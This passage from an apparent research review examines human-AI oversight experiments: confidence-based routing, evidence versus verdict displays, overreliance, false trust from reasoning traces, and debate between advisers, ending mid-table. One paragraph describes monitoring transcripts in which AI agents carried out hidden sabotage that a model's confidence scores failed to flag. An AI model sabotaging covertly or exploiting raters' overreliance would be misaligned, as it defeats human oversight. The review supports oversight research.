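Routing also limits how much people can improve accuracy. The AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were in sentences that no person looked at. Even perfect raters would therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. If more sentences were sent to people, they could catch more of the errors, but they would also change more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

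The 1.6-point gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Jain and colleagues compared many thresholds on the 1,918 sentences and chose one of the best. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on one exact value. In a later round with fresh ratings, the best thresholds were again between 0.62 and 0.75, but that round used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it did not test whether the threshold would work on new sentences.

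Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did use separate data in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up project that Jain directed. They chose their thresholds on 40% of the items and measured accuracy on the other 60%. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which stated its own confidence, and the tasks ranged from reading comprehension to graduate-level science. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four of the 952 test items. On factual questions that required a web search, the task most like Jain and colleagues' own, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. This gain is also 1.6 points, but it amounts to three of 180 questions, too few to confirm the earlier result.

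People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The AI's confidence scores were too unreliable to identify those items. On transcripts in which raters had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the scores were no better than chance at separating the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. On one set of these transcripts, in which AI agents had sometimes carried out hidden sabotage, GPT-5-mini was right only 59% of the time but its confidence scores were still high, so routing by confidence would send few of its errors to a person.

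### The nine displays

People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether the AI could still help people with these sentences. They split Prolific raters into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no assistance, and each of the other nine saw a different display of the AI's work.

The simplest display of the AI's research showed only its search queries and the web page snippets they returned. A second, evidence-only assistance, added the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence, with links to their sources. Six others showed different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence score, ranging from all three along with the evidence to the overall verdict alone. The ninth was a debate, in which raters saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one concluding that the sentence was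 accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

The assistance appeared in a blue box above the sentence, where raters could read it before forming a view, so the experiment cannot separate anchoring from trust. Raters received plenty of warnings. The tutorial told them that the AI was still learning and that they should be critical of it, the box carried a notice that its contents could be misleading, and a label marked each verdict as possibly incorrect.

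Each group made about 1,200 judgements on the 280 sentences, including about 470 on sentences that the AI got wrong. The table shows average individual accuracy for the displays with published totals.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
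| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The team-accuracy formula confirms that these figures fit together. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the accuracy of raters who saw search results and evidence should be

T = (0.605 × 79.3) + (0.395 × 64.0) = 73.3%

which matches the published total. The same sum for unassisted raters gives 67.4%, close to the 67.3% in the statistical appendix. One figure caption puts their accuracy at 69.3%, which would cut the benefit of evidence from 6 points to 4, but the formula shows that the caption is wrong.

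### Verdicts and overreliance

The 45% in the table is calculated with the same formula, not taken from the paper. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on 86% of the sentences where the AI was right. Since their overall accuracy was 69.8%, they must have been right on about 45% of the sentences where it was wrong, about 16 points below unassisted raters. This is clear overreliance (p < 0.001), and it cancelled most of the benefit. When the display also included the confidence score, raters were right on 84% of the sentences where the AI was right, and their accuracy again fell significantly where it was wrong.

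The verdicts made raters more likely to agree with the AI without making them better at telling when it was right. Unassisted raters agreed with the AI on about 71% of the sentences it got right and 39% of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. (This counts every wrong answer on the AI's errors as agreement, although a few raters may have answered that they could not assess the sentence.) Raters shown evidence, reasoning and verdicts agreed on 86% and 55%, a gap of 31 points. Raters shown only evidence agreed on 79% and 36%, a gap of 43 points.

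Raters also overrelied on verdicts that came with only a confidence score (p = 0.042). The score was well calibrated and never above 62% on these 280 sentences, and raters were told to read it as the likelihood that the AI had reached the right rating. Although such scores meant that the AI was not much better than a coin toss, raters who saw them were still less accurate on the AI's errors than people working alone.

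Jain and colleagues conclude that raters tend to overrely on a verdict when something else accompanies it, because the verdict alone did not reduce accuracy significantly. The evidence for that distinction is weak. In their regression, the coefficient for verdicts with confidence was −0.356, which was significant at the 5% level, but the largest fall they class as non-significant was nearly the same size, at −0.343. It would be unsafe to assume from this that a verdict alone is harmless.

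In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this incentive, unassisted raters did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong than without it (67.1% against 61.4%, p = 0.049), which suggests that they tried harder. But raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts still scored far below unassisted raters on those sentences (p < 0.001), so the incentive seems to have done little to make people question the AI.

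### Why evidence alone did better

Only the display of search results with evidence significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences (p = 0.023). Raters given this display never saw the AI's verdicts. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points on sentences the AI had judged correctly (p = 0.009) and by a non-significant 2.5 points on sentences it had judged incorrectly. About five-sixths of the overall gain came from the first group.

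Jain and colleagues argue that this display keeps the useful part of the AI's work and removes the part most likely to mislead. The AI is good at finding relevant pages, but its conclusions about uncertain sentences are often wrong. Raters who see only the quotations have to draw their own conclusions.

Their argument also implies that the best display depends on which cases people receive. Compared with the fuller display, which included verdicts, the evidence display lowered accuracy by about 7 points where the AI was right and raised it by about 19 where the AI was wrong. At those rates, the display with verdicts would produce higher accuracy once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the cases. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, so the evidence display suits those better. It was right on about 92% of the confident cases, which favours showing verdicts, but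 the AI alone was more accurate on those cases than raters with any display. Jain and colleagues later varied the display by level of confidence, and this did no better than using a single display throughout.

The statistical case for evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Even if no display had any effect, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of the nine comparisons with the unassisted group would reach p = 0.023, assuming the comparisons are independent. Raters with evidence did significantly better than those with a debate or with verdicts and confidence scores, but not significantly better than those with any of the other six displays. In the test with bonuses, evidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, a smaller gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

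The data also do not rule out that evidence does some harm when the AI is wrong. Jain and colleagues describe evidence as helping when the AI is right without hurting when it is wrong. The claim that it does not hurt rests on the change from 61.5% to 64.0%. Judging by the standard errors of similar comparisons in the study, a 95% interval for that change would run from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10. This excludes a loss as large as the 16 points seen with the fuller display.

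The analysis also sorts the sentences only by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, which is a problem for raters who saw no verdict, because the information they did see may have been correct even when the verdict was wrong. For example, the AI might find a reliable page with the correct date of a treaty, quote it, and then misread it. The verdict would be wrong, but the quotation would lead a careful reader to the right answer. Jain and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that a better measure would account for whether the displayed information was correct.

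The way they computed confidence makes such cases plausible. On a sentence with a confidence of 0.62 or less, at least 38% of the AI's outputs reached the opposite verdict, so the material it found may often have supported either conclusion. The 64.0% figure therefore does not show how raters would cope with bad evidence, such as quotations from unreliable sites or a selection that left out one side. To find out, researchers would have to grade the evidence separately or give some raters a deliberately misleading selection.

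### Displays that made little difference

Raters who saw only search results, or a debate, were about as accurate as unassisted raters, whether the AI was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the assistance, but this is doubtful for search results. All nine displays slowed raters down, and search results slowed them the most. Raters probably did read the search results but had to pick out the useful passages themselves, whereas the evidence display picked them out for raters.

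The debate gave raters about twice as much text as the next longest display, so they had more reason to skip it. The AI also wasn't trained to argue for an assigned side. Jain and colleagues took the best of the outputs that happened to reach each verdict. The experiment is therefore a weak test of debate in general, and other researchers have tried versions with longer exchanges. Still, its result resembles Si and colleagues' finding that contrastive explanations prevented overreliance but lost the help that a correct explanation gives.

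Jain and colleagues count as underreliance any error on a sentence that the AI judged correctly, and by that standard no display came close to eliminating it. This definition is too broad, because a rater who sees only quotations, and never the AI's verdict, cannot reject that verdict. Such a rater's errors may instead come from poor evidence or from misreading good evidence.

Xu and colleagues later tested a display that offered more than a single verdict but less than a debate. For each question, raters saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation. On low-confidence questions, this raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call the difference overreliance because raters adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the AI was wrong. But raters in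 those cases were no less accurate than unassisted raters, so the suggestions did no net harm there. Raters got some science and reasoning questions wrong despite a correct suggestion. The right answer to these was often listed second, so raters may have anchored on the first.

### The 91.3% result

The ten-group experiment produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues tested the evidence display again with 264 raters and collected about six ratings per sentence. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. When these votes replaced the unassisted ones, accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3% (p = 0.001). This final accuracy is the study's main result and is 3.6 points higher than the AI's alone.

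Both figures use the same AI verdicts for the confident cases, so the whole difference comes from the raters. But the unassisted votes came from the first round and the assisted votes from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues equalised the number of ratings per sentence between the two rounds but could not do the same for the raters' experience. They acknowledge that practice may partly explain the high accuracy in the later round. The significance test shows that the two sets of votes differed, but not that the evidence caused the difference.

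A third round provides a fairer comparison because its four conditions ran at the same time and drew on the same pool of raters. One group worked unassisted, one saw search results and evidence, and two saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts, one with a confidence score and one without. An average of 471 people took part in each condition, and together they covered all 1,918 sentences.

By then the unassisted raters had become more accurate. They were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the uncertain ones, up from 67.3% in the second round. Routing with their majority votes gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. So about half of the 2-point rise from 89.3% to 91.3% appeared without any assistance, although this round had fewer ratings per sentence (3.6). Evidence raised overall accuracy by only another 0.2 points, to 90.5%, and Jain and colleagues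 found that it had no significant effect on the uncertain sentences.

The two results are compatible if evidence helps newer raters but stops helping as they learn to find good sources themselves. The second round, in which the unassisted and assisted groups also worked at the same time, suggests that evidence helps less practised raters, subject to the doubts about multiple comparisons. The third round gives no reason to expect that it helps practised raters. The case for routing is stronger than the case for showing raters evidence, because routing beat the AI alone with both sets of unassisted votes.

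### What verdicts did to practised raters

In the third round, raters who saw the fullest display, with verdicts and confidence scores, were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 74.1% for unassisted raters (p = 0.004). This display had not reduced overall accuracy in the second round. The AI's verdicts had not changed, but raters had become more accurate on their own, so following the AI could now lower their accuracy more. Unassisted accuracy had risen by almost 7 points as the pool became more skilled, but raters who saw the verdicts gained little or nothing from that skill. Their 70.0% was close to the 69.8% that less practised raters had scored with nearly the same display.

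Jain and colleagues attribute the higher unassisted accuracy to raters' practice on the study's tasks and on similar ones for other teams. But they did not track individuals from round to round, so better raters may also have been more likely to return. If raters improve with practice, a developer could show beginners evidence and withdraw it later. If weaker raters merely leave, the developer could get the same improvement by selecting better raters at the start. In either case, a display that helps one group of raters may harm a more skilled one.

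The third round is also relevant to the risk that raters who share an assistant will share its errors. On the uncertain sentences, majority voting raised the accuracy of unassisted raters from 74.1% to about 78%. For raters who saw verdicts and confidence scores, accuracy with voting was about 69%, slightly below their individual accuracy of 70.0%. Both voting figures were calculated from the overall routed accuracy. Voting corrected some of the mistakes that people made independently, but it did not improve accuracy among raters who had all read the same verdict.

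## Question answering with AI explanations, reasoning traces and sources

Google DeepMind's raters could search the web, so they didn't have to rely only on the AI's explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) didn't let participants search. They showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and asked whether each answer was correct. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but most could not have solved the problems.

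Palod and colleagues chose such hard problems because people who can work out an answer themselves may ignore the explanation, which would hide any difference between good and bad explanations. An evaluation of *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns a model's reasoning into diagrams, ran into this difficulty. Its questions were easy to check, and participants judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly whether they saw a diagram or the raw text. But results from problems that participants can't solve may not apply to skilled raters, or to anyone who can look things up.

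The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of about 25 people. The first group saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The fourth read a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and the fifth read a contrastive explanation, which argued both for and against the answer.

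A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and contrastive explanations afterwards. It was not told whether the answers were right, so its objections could be speculative. In the paper's example, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, but the case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, that R1 had not made.

### Two measures of false trust

The table combines the paper's main results. To accept an answer means to judge it correct.

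| What participants saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
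| Contrastive explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix and are consistent with the other columns. The main text gives slightly different figures for four of the groups. Its figure for the trace is 60.4%, the same as for the contrastive explanation.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%. They also report misjudgement, the share of wrong answers that people accept, which is a more direct measure of being misled. It was highest with the one-sided explanation, at 58.0%.

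The two measures rank the groups differently because false trust also depends on how people treat right answers. With p, r and w as in the team-accuracy formula, people accept a share r of the right answers and 1 − w of the wrong ones. False trust is then

F = (1 − p)(1 − w) ÷ [pr + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

Because half of the answers were right, p cancels out, and F, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, is (1 − w) ÷ (r + 1 − w). For the answer-only group this is 0.542 ÷ (0.604 + 0.542), or 47.3%. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but F fell to 43.9% because acceptance of right answers rose by about 14 points.

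A developer can use false trust to judge how far to rely on an answer that a rater has approved, and misjudgement to estimate how many of the model's errors raters will approve. Someone who accepted every answer in this study would have had a misjudgement rate of 100% but a false trust of 50%, barely worse than the answer-only group. False trust also changes with the AI's accuracy. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, false trust would have been about 9% in the answer-only group and 8% with one-sided explanations.

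### Whether reasoning traces persuade or inform

The paper's main claim is that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Palod and colleagues write in the introduction that both significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But by their own definition, false trust was lower in every group that saw an explanation than in the group that saw none. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute the high false trust in that last group to participants' limited knowledge.

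Misjudgement does not support the claim about traces either. People who read traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than the answer-only group did, and the same share of the wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points, the same as in the contrastive group, compared with 6 points in the answer-only group. It is therefore hard to see why the paper says that only contrastive explanations genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong. Trace readers accepted more of both right and wrong answers than readers of contrastive explanations did, so they would do better with an accurate AI and worse with a poor one.

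The claim fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with them. But each figure is based on about 100 judgements, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18. For the same reason, traces could have raised or lowered acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 14 points without the study detecting it.

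The significance tests compare each group only with the contrastive group, never with the answer-only group, so they don't settle the matter. Two of the twelve comparisons on accuracy and acceptance reached significance. Compared with people who saw contrastive explanations, those who saw only the answer were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032), and those who saw one-sided explanations were more likely to accept a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests. Both also depend on the statistical model, a regression that allows for differences between participants and between problems. The appendix gives an interval of −2.6 to 17.0 points for the raw difference in accuracy, which includes zero, and a simple test on the raw counts gives p-values of about 0.15 and 0.12 for the two results. Traces and contrastive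 explanations did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.93) or in wrong answers accepted (p = 0.14).

### Results by familiarity

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows the accuracy of their later judgements.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer immediately | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
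| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Contrastive explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that people who know a problem need no explanation, and that contrastive explanations are best for people who are unsure. The first column has too few judgements to rank the explanations. It contains 35 judgements in the answer-only group, 24 in the summary group, and only 11 to 13 in each of the others, calculated from the published percentages.

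The other two columns are more useful because they cover the situation the study was meant to create, in which people cannot check the answer. Across these problems, accuracy was about 47% with the answer alone and 60% with either a trace or a contrastive explanation. The 95% interval for this 13-point difference is roughly 3 to 24 points, if the judgements are treated as independent. This comparison is not in the paper and needs confirmation in a new sample, but it is the best evidence in the study that traces inform people. The overall totals understate the difference because the answer-only group claimed to know 18% of the answers immediately, compared with 6% in the trace group. This imbalance also calls for caution, since the groups may have differed in other ways.

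Results were worse with summaries than with full traces on the problems that people thought they might solve (51.8% against 61.7%). If this difference is not due to chance, it matters because most users see summaries rather than full traces. A summary leaves out the hesitations and repeated checks in a trace, which might have warned a reader that the model was struggling.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the traces helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Yet the traces were R1's own working, whereas DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations for answers it had not produced. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they called the trace helpful and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they called it unhelpful. A convincing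 trace may make people less critical. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just accepted an answer is likely to call its reasoning helpful.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar association in an experiment with reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Agreement with the model's answer was the strongest predictor of readers' trust in it, even when the reasoning was flawed. Readers who reported more trust detected fewer errors. They seldom noticed missing steps, perhaps because they filled them in themselves.

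### Explanations and links to sources

The answer-only group in the JEE study is too small to show whether explanations make people accept more wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. The study also added links to sources that participants could use to check the AI's claims.

In an initial study, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. Asking ChatGPT to explain or reconsider its answer seldom helped. When participants repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Checking sources was more useful. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on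 each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the mistake by looking at the sources.

In the main experiment, each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI whose replies the researchers had prepared. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one reply gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added three links, and one added both. The researchers had told ChatGPT to write two versions of the explanation for each question, one arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and mostly led to accurate pages. Participants could open the links but were told not to search elsewhere.

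| What Theta's reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The accuracy column averages participants' accuracy when Theta's answer was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy is low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. The wrong answer to such a question usually seems more plausible, so people who saw only Theta's answer accepted it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. All participants saw Theta's answer, so the experiment compares types of reply and cannot show how much worse people did than they would have without it.

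Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points (p = 0.002) and of wrong answers by 4.6 points when there were no links. Both figures are close to those for one-sided explanations in the JEE study (14 and 4 points). The 4.6-point rise could be due to chance, but explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points when links were present. The two effects average about 6.7 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 11), which is reasonable evidence that fluent explanations cause people to accept more errors. The effect is smaller than the 14-point drop in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

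Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When participants saw only the answer, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. When they also saw an explanation, both figures fell to 28%. Confidence rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers.

Links had the more useful effect. When answers came without an explanation, links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6, and the two effects differed significantly (p = 0.002). Links helped even though participants opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link still answered correctly only 37% of the time, but this was higher than the 24% for those who left the links closed and the 20% when there were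 no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people opened links.

Whether to show an explanation as well as links depends on how accurate the AI is. Adding the explanation raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points where Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 where Theta was wrong. At these rates, links alone are better only when the AI is right less than 57% of the time. But people who saw both would do worse than the AI alone when it is right more than about 53% of the time. These break-even points apply to questions that most people get wrong, and people might treat Theta differently if it made fewer mistakes. Like the evidence display in Google DeepMind's study, links alone suit cases where the AI is unreliable. They also depend on good sources, and Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could make a reply look trustworthy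 without giving people a way to check it.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002).

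This agrees with the fact-checking experiment, where contradictions were the most common reason for correctly rejecting ChatGPT's explanations. But the contradictions arose by accident, in only three questions, and people may have rejected those answers more often for other reasons. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to show different people consistent and contradictory explanations of the same answer. People still accepted seven in ten of the answers, even though the contradictions were in short paragraphs that needed no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for readers.

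### Confidence and the length of explanations

A yes-or-no judgement does not show how sure people are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to estimate the probability that an AI model's answer was correct, and compared these estimates with the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For short trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the answer and the explanation but not the model's confidence scores.

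The experiments used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, and each judged 40 answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured the gaps between people and models in calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is close to what Lee and See called resolution.

To calculate calibration error, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into bands by estimated probability and found the difference in each band between the average estimate and the share of correct answers. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If someone gave every answer an 80% chance of being correct and 55% were, the error would be 0.25. People's error was much larger than the models' own. It was about 0.29 when they judged GPT-3.5's answers, mainly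 because they overestimated its accuracy. The choice of questions probably enlarged this gap. The researchers selected questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, which left the models right on only 50% to 63% of them, so people who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

The discrimination gap is less open to that objection because it does not depend on the overall level of the estimates. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers through the explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do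 measurably better. In the JEE study, by contrast, people who claimed to know the answer to a particular problem were usually good judges of it.

A second set of experiments, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and the confidence expressed in the replies. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies gave the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", with no reasons. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

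Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have produced this mismatch. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so a model trained on those preferences learns to write them even when its answer is doubtful. The researchers also hypothesize that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever text best supports that answer. The experiments test neither idea.

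### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Phrases such as "I am not sure" strongly affected people's estimates, so Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if the model used them only when its confidence was low. They simulated this with data from the second set of experiments, in which the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to agree. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, but no participants saw a set of explanations matched in this way. The researchers set the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence by an optimisation procedure, though they report that the exact settings made little difference. People who used such a system for longer might learn that the phrases were informative and give them more weight.

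Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, participants were right on 51% of the questions and the model on 52%. With PaLM 2, participants were right on 45% and the model on 47%. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The results were no better in the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence.

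The reason is that people who rejected the model's choice needed their own knowledge to pick the right one of the three remaining options. A rater who only has to approve or reject the answer does not need to pick another, so the same improvement in discrimination could make her more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues did not ask participants for that kind of judgement.

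## Reading-comprehension questions with one AI adviser or two opposed ones

Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues read a single reply, which they could not question and nobody argued against. Other researchers have tested setups in which people can question an adviser or hear another adviser argue against it. They mostly use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mainly science-fiction stories. People can answer the questions if they read the whole text, but often get them wrong if they skim it for 45 seconds. In these experiments, the advisers read the story, while the judge who has to choose an answer gets only a few minutes with it or no access. The judge must then rely on advisers who know more than she does, as a rater may have to with an advanced AI. The researchers know the right answer, so they can score her.

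In a consultancy, the judge hears from one adviser, who argues for an assigned answer. The researchers assign the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's arguments.

### Short written arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used people as advisers. They hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers, given 90 seconds to look at the story, chose between two answers in three conditions: with the story alone, with the quotations for both answers added, and with both the quotations and the arguments added.

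Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. In the largest of three groups of questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same in the other two groups. Longer arguments attracted slightly more votes, although arguments for right answers were not longer than those for wrong ones. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

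Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer responded to the other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), where new writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The 16 best judges from a pilot had five minutes per judgement and could abstain. Judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% with quotations, arguments and rebuttals, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% with quotations alone. When the researchers changed the payments to reward abstaining more, the two conditions had almost the same error rate (13.3% and 13.7%). None of these differences was significant, so the paper's warning that debate may harm accuracy is stronger than its data justify.

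### Questioning an unreliable model

Conversation with an AI produced much better results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat freely with an early Anthropic chatbot while they answered four-option QuALITY questions. They had five minutes per question and could search the story themselves. A separate group, with no time limit, answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects.

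| Accuracy | QuALITY | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model, asked directly | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model, with its best prompting method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 86.0% | 78.0% |

This is complementarity by a wide margin, and every participant in the analysis scored above 71% with the model's help. Participants' notes suggest how they did it. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation containing the answer, or searched the story for a distinctive term the model had mentioned, such as "radium gun". On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic and its long chains of reasoning. Some avoided anchoring, without being instructed to, by asking about separate facts before asking for an answer. One explained that this helped them "not get primed into believing false answers".

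The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues removed the best unaided participant from each task because the experiment needed people who could not do well alone. The person they removed from QuALITY had scored 89% without help, so the model would have added little. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which raters seldom do. This feedback could have taught them when to trust the model, although accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

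Participants still accepted some confidently stated falsehoods. On QuALITY, the four participants' combined vote had the highest possible confidence on 89 questions and was wrong on 12% of them. The model was also meant to be helpful, so the experiment does not show how people would cope with a model that argued for wrong answers.

### One adviser or two who disagree

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested people with such advisers. Judges saw the advisers' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, but not the story itself. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as advisers and judges. GPT-4 was also an adviser in some sessions.

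The judge decided when to stop, and reported a probability for each answer. Her score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she prolonged the session. The logarithm punishes confident errors severely. For example, a judge who gives the right answer a probability of 80% loses about 0.3 points, and one who gives it 20% loses 2.3.

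Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human advisers with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn the model wrote 16 arguments, and a selection step chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers recruited 30 judges, kept 21 who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well, and collected 953 judgements on 47 questions.

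| Advisers | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
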